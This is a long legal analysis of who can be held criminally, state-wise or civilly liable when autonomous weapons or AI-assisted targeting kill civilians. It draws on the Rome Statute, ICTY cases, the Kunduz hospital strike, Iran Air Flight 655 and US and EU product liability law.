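The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the treaty that founded the ICC, lists war crimes in Article 8. One is "intentionally directing attacks against" civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. The prosecutor must show that the accused directed an attack during an armed conflict, that civilians were its target, and that the accused intended them to be. Separate provisions protect civilian objects and hospitals.

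The war crime of attacking civilians is committed when the attack is launched, according to a 2008 ICC decision quoted by Case Matrix Network, which compiles international criminal case law. A commander who sends a loitering munition against a column of refugees has therefore committed the crime even if the munition crashes in an empty field. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), by contrast, required death, serious injury or a similarly grave result.

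The other crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause incidental civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. The words "clearly" and "overall" are not in Additional Protocol I's ordinary proportionality rule, so an attack can break that rule without being a crime at the ICC. The accused must also have personally judged the expected harm excessive, or at least have known the facts and gone ahead without caring. An officer who honestly but foolishly overestimated the value of destroying a lorry therefore has a defence.

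Prosecutors use this provision against people far from the front. In March 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet, over strikes on Ukrainian power plants and substations. The prosecution argued that some of these sites were civilian objects, and that for any that were military objectives the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive (Khan, 2024, *Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC*). The strikes went on for about five months, and a long campaign makes it much easier to prove that a commander knew what harm the next strike would cause.

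Article 8 has important omissions. Its list for civil wars includes attacking civilians but not causing excessive harm, so the ICC cannot try anyone for causing excessive harm in a civil war. Article 8 does not make failing to take precautions a war crime in either civil or international wars. It also has no general crime of indiscriminate attack, meaning one that strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction. Yet in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo (2022) considers this the violation that autonomous weapons are most likely to cause. ICC judges have filled the gap by treating indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, but Bo points out that someone who fails to aim properly has usually taken a risk rather than aimed at civilians.

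### When the guilty thought comes later

The accused must have the required state of mind while doing the forbidden act. With a rifle, the two nearly always happen together, but a loitering munition can search for hours after its crew has launched it. In the earlier example, a crew lawfully launched such a munition against radars in a valley, and families then camped beside one of the radars. Suppose the crew learn of the camp and could call the munition off, but let it continue because they don't care what happens to the families.

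A failure to act after an innocent launch is hard to fit into Article 8 of the Rome Statute, which refers to "directing" and "launching" attacks. Most national laws treat an omission as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to prevent the result and was able to. Additional Protocol I also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act. But the states that negotiated the Rome Statute deleted a draft provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about the legal effect of that deletion.

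Bo adds that liability for omissions normally applies to crimes defined by their result, such as causing death. The ICC's crime of attacking civilians is defined by conduct, so it is harder to convict someone who let an attack succeed, even though the same definition makes it easy to convict someone whose attack failed.

A prosecutor might do better to argue that the attack lasts until the munition strikes, and that a crew who can recall the munition but choose to let it keep searching are still directing the attack. This would fit the ICRC's view that the duty to cancel applies throughout the search. No court has decided the point, and it will matter more as soldiers spend more time supervising weapons than firing them.

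### What the accused must have had in mind

Unless another provision sets a different standard, Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know of a circumstance, such as the presence of a school, if they are aware that it exists.

Suppose a commander sends munitions against army lorries on a road that buses also use, and the munitions destroy a bus. Whether she can be convicted of attacking civilians depends on what she was thinking when she launched them.

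| State of mind | What she was thinking | ICC | ICTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | She wanted to hit buses | Enough | Enough |
| Knowledge | She wanted the lorries, but was practically certain that the munitions would also pick out buses | Disputed | Enough |
| Recklessness | She saw a real risk to buses and accepted it | Probably not enough | Enough |
| Negligence | She never thought about buses, though a careful officer would have | Not enough | Not enough |

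The second row is disputed because intending a consequence may not be the same as making someone the object of an attack. Bo believes that practical certainty satisfies the mental element. The objection is that a pilot who bombs an arms factory may be practically certain that a night watchman will die, yet the law of war permits the attack if the harm is not excessive. If foreseeing a death always meant attacking the person who died, every such pilot would be a war criminal and the proportionality rule would have no purpose.

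The objection is less convincing when the weapon selects a bus as its target. The watchman dies because he is near the target, whereas the munition dives at the bus. A court could reasonably hold that a commander who is practically certain this will happen has directed an attack at buses as well as lorries. It could also treat the wrongly selected buses as incidental harm, and ask only whether that harm was excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying the lorries. Courts have seldom had to choose between these two approaches in cases involving conventional weapons.

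### Galić and the disagreement over recklessness

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994, while the corps shelled the city and sniped at its residents. According to *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the ICTY's summary of the trial judgment, the judges held that the crime of wilfully attacking civilians covers recklessness but not "mere negligence". The prosecution also had to prove that the attacker was aware that the victims were civilians. If their status was in doubt, it had to show that no reasonable person could have believed they were combatants.

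The ICTY (2006) upheld this on appeal, relying on a commentary to Additional Protocol I. A reckless person accepts that a result may happen without being certain of it, while a negligent person acts without thinking about the act or its consequences. Case Matrix Network quotes a later appeal by General Pavle Strugar, in which the judges confirmed that recklessness is enough.

Galić would probably have been convicted even if the law on attacking civilians required more than recklessness. The judges convicted him of a campaign whose primary purpose was to spread terror, a crime for which recklessness is not enough, and dismissed the separate counts of attacking civilians because the terror conviction covered the same conduct. The appeal judges later raised his sentence from 20 years to life, as IWPR's *Life Sentence for the Siege of Sarajevo* reports. His case is good authority for the meaning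 of "wilfully", but it is not an example of a commander imprisoned for recklessness alone.

The ICTY's approach to evidence may prove as important as its definition of recklessness. In another case, against Tihomir Blaškić, judges relied partly on Croat forces' use of "baby-bombs", home-made mortars that nobody could aim accurately, to infer that the forces had wanted to hit Muslim civilians. A commander who releases a munition in a crowded town, knowing that it cannot tell a bus from an army lorry, would invite the same inference. The tribunal insisted, however, that judges must draw it case by case. An army that uses such a weapon may want to kill civilians, or may have no other weapon.

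Most readings of Article 30 exclude recklessness, because someone who thinks a result may happen is not aware that it will. Some lawyers would still admit *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept covering a person who foresees a possible result and reconciles himself to it. The difference has practical consequences. In September 2026 the UN mission that investigated the school strike in Minab found the US forces reckless and called the attack a war crime. Judges who applied the tribunal's standard could agree, but at the ICC the same finding would probably lead to an acquittal. (The court could not ordinarily hear the case anyway, since neither Iran nor the United States is a member.)

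Bo (2021) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* that a lower standard, recklessness or *dolus eventualis*, would better capture the guilt of someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians. But she concludes that most people who work with partly autonomous weapons, or with AI that helps people choose targets, would not meet even this standard. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and working with the machine changes what a person is aware of. An operator who sees a vehicle labelled "army lorry", with no sign of doubt, may never consider that the vehicle could be a bus.

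Human Rights Watch likewise says that the opacity of AI makes it harder to convict operators for a machine's unpredictable actions. But opacity does not always help the accused. If a commander has been told that nobody understands how the software will behave in a town, and she sends it into one, she is aware of a serious risk even if she can't foresee the particular error that follows.

### The hospital in Kunduz

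Unintended killings often go unpunished even when no autonomous weapon is involved. Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, including patients and medical staff. Afghan forces had asked for an attack on a different building, an intelligence headquarters the Taliban had seized.

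The US military's investigation, released in April 2016, described a series of mistakes. The crew took off in a hurry, without the usual briefing or the list of sites they must not attack. They believed someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved further away, and from there the coordinates they had been given led their sensors to an open field. They looked for a nearby building that matched a spoken description and chose the hospital. When they returned to their original position, the targeting system pointed to the correct building, but they trusted the description. Just before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list, and nobody there noticed the match.

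The investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but concluded that this was not a war crime, because nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative penalties, such as reprimands or removal from command, and none faced criminal charges.

On these findings, an ICC prosecutor would have had little chance of a conviction. The war was an internal conflict, so the prosecutor could not have charged the crime of causing excessive harm, and the crime of attacking a hospital requires intent. Case Matrix Network suggests that recklessness may not be enough for attacks on such protected buildings. The crew thought they were attacking the Taliban, and under Article 32 a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind.

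Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, the outcome is less certain. Crew members were reckless if they realised they might have the wrong building and fired anyway, but at most negligent if they were sure it was the right one, however poor their grounds. American military law also punishes negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, neither of which requires an intention to kill civilians. The lack of a trial after Kunduz was therefore partly a decision by the armed forces, not just a result of how war crimes are defined.

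### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Article 28, on command responsibility, offers prosecutors an easier mental standard. For a military commander, the prosecutor must prove five things:

1. She had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces concerned.
2. Those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
3. She knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
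4. She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.
5. The crime resulted from her failure to control the forces properly.

"Should have known" covers a commander who was negligent about what her troops were doing, whereas Article 30 would not. The third element is harder to prove for a civilian superior, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

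An autonomous weapon is not a subordinate, as the lawyer Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article "A Weapon is No Subordinate" argues. If it were, a court could convict a commander who should have known that it would attack a bus. She may control the weapon more completely than she controls any soldier, but the second element requires a crime, and a munition cannot commit one. Rethinking SLIC, a research project on secondary liability for international crimes, explains that a robot's lack of mens rea may mean there is no underlying crime for which the commander could be liable. The fourth element makes little sense for a machine either, since nobody can refer a munition for prosecution.

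More capable software does not obviously change this. A future system might understand an order and the reasons against it, but the Rome Statute gives the ICC jurisdiction only over "natural persons". States could amend the statute to treat weapons as subordinates, but they would then be convicting commanders of a grave crime for negligence with equipment, while a soldier who negligently fires a rifle at a civilian commits no crime under the statute.

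Under command responsibility, a commander can still be liable for war crimes committed by subordinates who use the weapon. If lieutenants deliberately send munitions against villages and their colonel ignores reports of it, the colonel is liable. If the lieutenants are only careless, they commit no war crime, so under Article 28 the colonel is not liable for failing to stop them.

A commander who orders the deployment herself may be directly liable under Article 25, which covers people who commit a crime, order it, or commit it through someone else. She can be guilty even if the operator believed her when she said the buses were carrying troops, because Article 25 applies whether or not the person she acted through is also guilty. But she must have acted with the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires. A prosecutor must therefore prove either the commander's own intent and knowledge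 or a crime by one of her subordinates, and an accident may involve neither.

### Four cases

In the simplest case, a commander who wants to drive people out of a town widens a munition's target profile to match any vehicle with a warm engine, then releases the munition over the only road out. This is an attack on civilians, and a court should convict her on proof of what she did and why. The weapon selected which cars to hit, but that does not affect her guilt, just as someone who bombs a market is guilty without choosing which passers-by die. An operator who knew the plan is guilty as well. He could not rely on her orders as a defence, because Article 33 rules that out when an order is manifestly unlawful.

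In the earlier example, five military vehicles were in an area with 295 civilian ones. Suppose the military vehicles are army lorries and the civilian ones are minibuses, each carrying about ten people fleeing the fighting. The commander knows this and has read the test report, so she is almost certain that her munitions will hit at least one minibus. She should expect them to hit about three, carrying about 30 civilians in total.

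She does not want these people to die, so a conviction for attacking civilians would depend on the disputed argument about practical certainty. The charge of causing excessive harm is stronger. Unless the lorries were unusually important, a court should find that she knew the harm would be clearly excessive, and convict her. In a civil war the ICC could not hear that charge, so she might well go free.

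If she confines the search to the smaller area, the chance of hitting any minibus is only about 22%. She then knows there is a risk but not that civilians will die, so the ICC would probably acquit her. She could still be convicted under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard. That would be harsh if the target was important and she had reduced the danger as far as she could, but fair if she could have waited an hour for the road to clear and did not bother.

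Nobody should be convicted for an unforeseeable malfunction. When the well-tested munition misidentified a trailer as a rocket launcher and killed two farm workers, the commander had neither intended their deaths nor seen any particular risk to them, and she was not even negligent. No subordinate committed a crime, so Article 28 does not apply. Philosophers may still disagree about who is morally responsible, but it would be unjust to punish someone who did everything that could be expected of her.

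The case of a developer who hides test results is more troubling. Suppose an engineer finds that the software mistakes one bus in ten for an army lorry. He deletes the result to save a contract and gives the army a figure of one in 10,000. Five years later, a commander relies on that figure, takes every other precaution, and a munition destroys a full bus. The engineer bears more of the blame than anyone else, but the ICC would almost certainly acquit him.

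The natural charge against the developer is aiding and abetting, which under Article 25 of the Rome Statute includes providing the means for a crime. It fails because the commander committed no crime for him to assist. It would probably fail even if she had, since Article 25 requires him to have helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and his purpose was to keep the contract. A prosecutor might argue instead that he committed the crime through an innocent commander, but would then have to prove that he intended an attack on civilians. That argument might work against an engineer who sabotaged the software in order to kill civilians.

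The five years between the deception and the strike are a smaller obstacle than they seem. The ICC has no time limit for prosecuting war crimes. In the meantime, officials reviewed the weapon, bought it and decided to use it, but they relied on his false figure, so he can hardly argue that their decisions broke the link between his lie and the deaths. Bo thinks that an opaque system may make causation impossible to establish, but here it would be fairly easy, provided that investigators could recover the original test and show that the bus was a type the software was known to misidentify.

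National courts are a better place to try him. He could face charges of fraud or of making false statements to the government, and in some countries manslaughter. War crimes at the ICC have no time limit, but the time limit for prosecuting a fraud may run out before anyone dies from it.

Suppliers have been convicted of helping with war crimes when they knew what their customers were doing. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two executives to death for supplying the gas used at Auschwitz. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq ingredients for chemical weapons. A software company would be in a similar position if it kept sending updates to an army after learning that the army was using the software to target civilians. The position of an engineer who hides a defect from a customer with lawful aims is different.

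### Proving what the accused knew

A munition that destroys itself also destroys any evidence it has not transmitted. To reconstruct a strike, investigators need the software version, the target profile, the area and hours of the search, and the confidence level required for an attack. They also need the sensor images, any warnings, and the times of any attempts to stop the weapon. The army that carried out the strike usually holds all of these records and may keep them secret, so foreign investigators may have only wreckage and witnesses.

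Even a complete log of the weapon's behaviour does not show what the commander knew. It might show that the software misidentified a bus, but a conviction depends on whether she had seen a test report or warning about that kind of error. An army could record who received each safety notice, who acknowledged it and what area they then approved for the weapon's use. These records could also protect careful officers by showing that the information they received was reassuring.

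Good records could also tempt commanders not to read them. Under Article 30, a commander who reads that her munition confuses buses with lorries faces more legal risk than one who leaves the report unopened. Courts may infer that a person who deliberately avoided the truth already suspected it, but this is difficult to prove if an officer says she was too busy to read the report. An army can remove much of the temptation by making it a disciplinary offence to launch a weapon without reading its safety notices.

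### Should the criminal law reach further?

Bo expects prosecutions to shift from people who attack civilians to people who fail to supervise, and from what a person intended to the risks they could foresee. States could support that shift by writing recklessness into the Rome Statute. They could add this lower standard to particular crimes in Article 8 without amending Article 30, which applies only "unless otherwise provided". Amending Article 8 is also procedurally easier, because a change takes effect for each member that accepts it, while a change to Article 30 would need ratification by seven-eighths of the members.

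Many officers would object that every attack carries some risk to civilians, so a recklessness standard could lead to the conviction of soldiers who took reasonable risks. The tribunal's definition, accepting the possibility of a result, does seem that broad when applied to a weapon with a published error rate. A better definition would require that the accused consciously took a serious and unjustified risk, which would protect the commander who chose the smaller area for an important target. Parties to Additional Protocol I must already punish wilful attacks on civilians, and its commentary defines "wilful" to include recklessness, so the change would be less radical than it sounds.

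Others argue that existing law is enough. Schmitt argues that a human remains responsible for deciding to use an autonomous weapon even if they don't control each engagement. Kevin Jon Heller points out that a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime either, and he expects autonomous weapons to make fewer such mistakes. Armies can also discipline people for carelessness that war crimes law doesn't cover, and this is quicker than a trial. People may also be franker about an accident if they don't fear prison, which would help an army learn from it.

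This view is right about honest mistakes but less reassuring about discipline, because the institution that made the mistake decides whom to punish and how severely. After Kunduz, the US armed forces could have brought criminal charges for negligence but used reprimands and similar measures instead. Adding recklessness to the Rome Statute would not have changed that decision, and would have no effect on states outside the court unless their forces committed crimes on a member's territory. Prosecutors independent of the chain of command might make more difference than a new definition.

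States could also create a new offence, such as deploying an autonomous weapon without the required tests or failing to supervise one. A national parliament could do this without a treaty. The difficulty is describing the forbidden conduct precisely enough for a soldier to obey. A criminal statute could prohibit "launching the weapon outside its approved area", but "failing to exercise meaningful human control" would be far too vague.

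The strongest case is for an offence of knowingly concealing or falsifying a weapon's safety results. It would apply to the engineer in the last of the four cases, and to any manager who told him to delete the file. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the engineer wanted civilians to die, or ask judges to second-guess a decision made in combat. The crime would be complete when he handed over the false figure, so he could be prosecuted before anyone was harmed.

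## What do states and manufacturers owe when no individual is guilty?

Even when prosecutors are right to charge nobody over a strike that killed civilians, the state that carried it out or the company that made the weapon may still owe compensation. Rethinking SLIC notes that state responsibility and civil liability do not require the guilty mind needed for a war crimes conviction. But victims' families seldom win anything in court. A state owes reparation only if it has broken a rule, few courts can hear the claim, and American law protects many arms manufacturers.

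### Whose act was it?

The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as customary law, according to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022). A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The breach may consist of what several officials did or failed to do.

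When an army uses an autonomous weapon, its actions are easy to attribute to the state. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, explains that armed forces are organs of the state, so whatever they do with AI is the state's conduct. This holds even when software picked the target. A state is responsible even for soldiers who disobey orders, so it can hardly escape responsibility because its equipment did something unexpected.

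A private engineer's mistake is not automatically the state's act. If a company loads the wrong signal into a munition's library, the claimant has to find something officials did wrong, such as buying the munition without testing it properly.

A strike by an armed group is harder to attribute to the state that backs it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, requires the state to have had effective control over the operation in which the violation occurred. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only overall control, such as a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions. Zigane prefers this looser test because opaque software makes it hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. But the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

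A state can also be responsible for helping another state break the law, if it knows the circumstances and gives the help to facilitate the violation. Zigane argues that American military aid to Israel meets these conditions. Knowledge is probably easier to prove than purpose, since a supplier can say it meant to support lawful operations.

### When is a wrong strike a breach?

In the earlier example, a well-tested munition killed farm workers because sunlight on plastic sheeting made their trailer look like a rocket launcher. The strike was the state's act. But if testing the munition and watching the fields for two days were all the army could feasibly do to verify the target, the state complied with Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and owes no reparation under that rule.

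The families' government could argue instead that the army broke the rule of distinction, but lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks it. On a strict reading, a state breaks the rule by directing force at people who are in fact civilians, whatever its soldiers believed. On a more lenient reading, it does not break the rule if the attacker reasonably took the target for a rocket launcher. The lenient reading fits the rest of the law better, because a duty to take feasible care in identifying targets would add little if every misidentification were already a breach. But it leaves the families without a legal claim. The ICRC's demand that users ensure that every possible strike is lawful might help them.

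State responsibility is more useful when many people have each been slightly careless, for instance in testing the weapon or passing on a warning about glare. None of them has committed a war crime, but their lapses together may show that the army did not do everything feasible.

Some of a state's duties, such as reviewing new weapons, also apply in peacetime, so a state can be responsible for a failure that happened years before a strike. States must obey the Geneva Conventions and also "ensure respect" for them. Bo and colleagues report that several authorities understand this second duty as one of due diligence, a standard of care whose content is still in dispute. Bo and colleagues also warn that when many people share the work, it may be difficult to establish when and where one of them breached an obligation.

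### What the state then owes

A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing, promise not to repeat it if the circumstances require, and make full reparation. Reisman's *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* quotes the 1928 Chorzów Factory case, in which the ICJ's predecessor said that reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal ...". Reparation can be restitution (putting things back as they were), compensation, or satisfaction, such as an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach.

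When the fault is in software, a promise not to repeat the act may matter more than compensation, because keeping that promise would mean withdrawing every munition with the same fault until engineers have fixed it.

In war, Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that violates the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol to pay compensation "if the case demands". The Hague Convention of 1907 contains almost the same rule, and it binds the United States, which never ratified the Protocol. Both treaties also make a party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. However, they require compensation only for violations, and do not say that victims can claim it themselves. Courts in Germany and Japan have rejected individuals' claims based on the 1907 rule.

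States also have duties to investigate. The Geneva Conventions require them to search for people suspected of the gravest violations and to suppress other violations. An army still needs to investigate when there is nobody to suspect, because it can't know whether a strike was an accident until someone has looked into it. Where human rights law applies, the right to life also requires an effective investigation. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights applied this duty to an air strike that a German colonel had ordered in Afghanistan in 2009, and found that the German authorities had met it. Bo and colleagues think that the digital logs of autonomous weapons could help investigators trace a decision to particular people, though opaque software may make it harder to assess what happened.

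### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes chased Iranian gunboats into Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz. Its new air-defence system, Aegis, was in a semi-autonomous mode that required the crew to authorise any launch. The crew mistook an Iranian airliner on its way to Dubai for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. All 290 people on board died, including 66 children.

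Accounts of Aegis's role differ. Crootof (2016) writes in *War Torts* that Aegis labelled the airliner an F-14 and that the crew fired despite data suggesting it was no threat. The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and shown the aircraft climbing, though crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The difference hardly affects American responsibility, since the crew and the equipment belonged to the US Navy, but it would matter a great deal in a lawsuit against the companies that built Aegis.

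In 1989 Iran asked the ICJ to declare that the United States had broken aviation treaties and other rules, to order it to stop, and to award reparation. The United States replied that the court had no jurisdiction. The court never ruled on jurisdiction or the merits, because the two governments settled in February 1996. Without admitting liability, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $250,000 for each person killed. Crootof adds that the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

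Within days of the shootdown, the United States had offered to compensate the families. Crootof infers that governments may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame, especially when accusers call the act a massacre. This is plausible, though a pending case also gave the United States a reason to settle.

After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, President Obama apologised, which *Designing Amends for Lawful Civilian Casualties* says presidents do only in exceptional cases. The United States again paid without accepting legal liability, but it gave the families only about $6,000 for each death, roughly a fortieth of what the airliner families received. One of the many differences between the two cases is that a government was suing on behalf of the airline passengers.

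### Why victims rarely win in court

Under current law, one state owes reparation to another. Abraham explains in *Frameworks for Accountability* that individuals are meant to benefit but have no right to claim reparation themselves. Families therefore depend on their own government, which may be an ally of the state that killed their relatives. Because the basic rules of IHL protect a common interest, other states may also demand that a violation stop. Zigane points out that they can also suspend arms exports but are reluctant to do so.

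A government willing to sue still needs a court that can hear the case. The International Court of Justice can do so only if both states have consented, and in April 2016 only 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted its jurisdiction in general. China, France, Russia and the United States had not. Iran would therefore struggle to bring a case there over the school in Minab.

National courts usually cannot hear such claims either, because one state's courts may not judge another state for the acts of its armed forces. The ICJ confirmed this in 2012, when it held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue it in Italian courts. A family could sue in the attacking state's own courts, but the US government, for example, has kept its immunity from claims over wartime combat.

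Secrecy is the other obstacle, because the army that carried out the strike holds the software and the logs. The ICJ's 2022 judgment on Uganda's war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo offers claimants some help, because it treated the burden of proof as flexible, so that it can shift to whichever state is better placed to establish a fact. Uganda had to show that it was not responsible for the damage in territory it had occupied. Judges could use the same reasoning to require an army to explain what its munition detected.

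But the case took 23 years, and the court awarded the Congo $325 million without explaining how it reached that figure. Abraham quotes one of the judges as saying such sums had been "snatched from thin air".

States can also set up a body to handle claims in bulk. A UN commission awarded about $52 billion for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and Iraq paid it out of its oil revenue. In December 2025, dozens of mostly European states signed a convention to create a claims commission for Ukraine. But Iraq had been defeated and was under orders from the Security Council, while Russia has not agreed to pay anything.

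### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which someone owes damages. Usually the victim must prove that the other party was careless, but some activities carry strict liability, which means that whoever does them must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. People who keep dangerous animals or use explosives are often strictly liable.

Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should be strictly liable for their autonomous weapons' "war torts", meaning serious violations of international humanitarian law. Victims or their representatives would have to show what the weapon did and which state it belonged to, but not who had made a mistake. This would suit weapons whose errors are hard to trace to anyone. States can also afford to pay, and are best placed to make the weapons safer and protect them from hackers. Strict liability would also give states a reason to launch fewer munitions,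 because even a careful state would pay for every unlawful strike. Under a rule of reasonable care, it would pay nothing however many it launched.

Crootof suggests that a treaty could create a tribunal only for these claims, which states might accept more readily than the wider jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Independent officials could bring cases for victims whose governments would not. A state could reduce what it owed by proving that a victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

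This version might still not help the farm workers' families, because if a careful and honest mistake does not violate IHL, the state has no violation to pay for. In a second article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) avoids this problem by proposing that states pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict whether or not they acted lawfully.

One objection to war torts is that they would put a price on unlawful killing. Crootof herself quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's remark that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". A rich state might treat civilian deaths as a running cost, perhaps a low one. An American payment voucher from Afghanistan listed the death of a wife as a service, quantity one, at a unit price of $2,500. But war torts would supplement criminal law, so anyone who killed civilians on purpose could still go to prison. And states already often pay nothing for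 accidental deaths. It would be more worrying if governments used payments to avoid investigating.

Abraham objects that the 2022 proposal confuses permissible harm with wrongdoing. The law of war allows some incidental civilian deaths, so treating the same deaths as wrongs would be contradictory. This is a good objection to the word "tort" but a weaker one to compensating victims, since governments also compensate people whose land they lawfully take for a road. Abraham accepts that states could combine a fault-based system with a no-fault administrative one.

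*War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) proposes something close to the administrative system. For eighty years, American law has required employers or the government to compensate civilian contractors for injuries from the hazards of war. The proposal would extend the idea to any civilian harmed by a state's military operations. The farm workers' families could then receive money without anyone having to decide whether the army had broken the law.

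Strict liability could also discourage armies from using safer weapons if it applied only to autonomous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army can fight a campaign with artillery, which will kill 20 civilians in lawful attacks, or with autonomous weapons, which will kill 10. It must pay $250,000 for each death that the rule covers.

| | Artillery | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths | 20 | 10 |
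| Cost if the rule covers only autonomous weapons | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Cost if the rule covers all weapons | $5 million | $2.5 million |

In the example, a liability rule that covers only autonomous weapons makes the more harmful choice cheaper, which is a reason to prefer a scheme that covers every weapon. In 2016 Crootof defended treating autonomous weapons differently because they can act unpredictably, and thought negligence might be a better standard for other weapons. Under either scheme, the payments are small compared with the cost of a campaign, and Abraham notes that Crootof doubts such a regime would directly make states more careful. Its main benefit would be that victims get paid.

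### Suing the manufacturer in America

A victim might be more likely to succeed by suing the company that made the weapon. In an ordinary product liability case, the claimant must show that a defect in the product caused the injury. A munition might be defective if it mistakes buses for army lorries, but not merely because it kills people. Human Rights Watch (2015) lists immunity for military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles to such claims.

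The most important American precedent is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed during a training exercise and the pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. The government cannot be sued for choosing a design, and the Supreme Court decided that suits against its contractors should not undermine that protection. It therefore blocked claims over the design of military equipment if three conditions are met:

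1. The United States approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about the dangers that the specifications involved.

Suppose a bus passenger's family sues the maker of a munition. If the army had approved the software's design in detail, knowing how often it mistook buses for lorries, the company would probably be protected. The company would probably not be protected if the army had asked only for a munition that finds lorries and let the company choose the training images. The court said that the maker of a stock model would not generally be protected either, which matters for companies that develop drones at their own expense and sell them ready-made. A company whose engineer had hidden a bad test result would fail the third condition.

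Lower courts added another defence, based on the government's immunity from claims arising out of combat. Relatives of some of those who died on Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that had helped to build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military uses force against. Some courts later extended the defence to contractors who had disobeyed the military's instructions.

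On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court ended that extension by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed on an American base in Afghanistan blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. The army found that the contractor, Fluor, had failed to supervise him. Winston Hencely, a soldier who was permanently disabled when he confronted the bomber, sued the company. The majority let his claim proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. The dissenting judges feared that juries would judge military decisions, since Fluor was likely to blame the army for giving the man access to the base.

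The case was about services, not weapon design, so *Boyle* still governs design claims. But the majority's reasoning makes it harder to defend the broad protection that *Koohi* gave manufacturers. The company may have decided to train the software on too few pictures of buses, even though the army decides whether to send the munition down a road that buses use. A company can therefore protect itself by getting the army to approve its software in detail, which would at least help the army better understand what it was buying. Foreign families would still have to pay for a lawsuit in the United States, where the government can withhold evidence as a state secret.

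### The European alternative

Since 1985, a European Union directive has made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, with no general exception for weapons. A producer has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with mandatory public regulations, but a specification in a defence ministry's contract is not obviously such a regulation, so this defence is narrower than the one in *Boyle*.

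A directive adopted in 2024 explicitly covers software. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. The rules apply to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, so they may not cover munitions made for export. A court would also have to decide whether European law applied to a death in a foreign war.

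Under the 1985 directive, most member states also excuse a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is narrower than its wording suggests, so it might not protect the maker of the munition that killed the farm workers, even though that defect seems to have been undiscoverable. In 2001 an English court applying the directive held suppliers liable for blood infected with hepatitis C because they knew that some of the blood carried the virus, even though for part of the period no test could have shown which bags were infected. The makers of image-recognition software likewise know that it will sometimes fail in ways they cannot predict. They might still avoid liability by arguing that people near a battlefield are not entitled to expect a weapon to be free of such errors.

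## What do armed forces and AI companies require today?

The rules that apply before a strike are mostly internal. A defence ministry writes them for its own staff and can usually change them without a vote in parliament. Some AI companies add their own limits by contract. The United States has published unusually detailed rules on autonomous weapons, and in 2026 a supplier that insisted on stricter limits sued the government for blacklisting it.

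### What Directive 3000.09 demands

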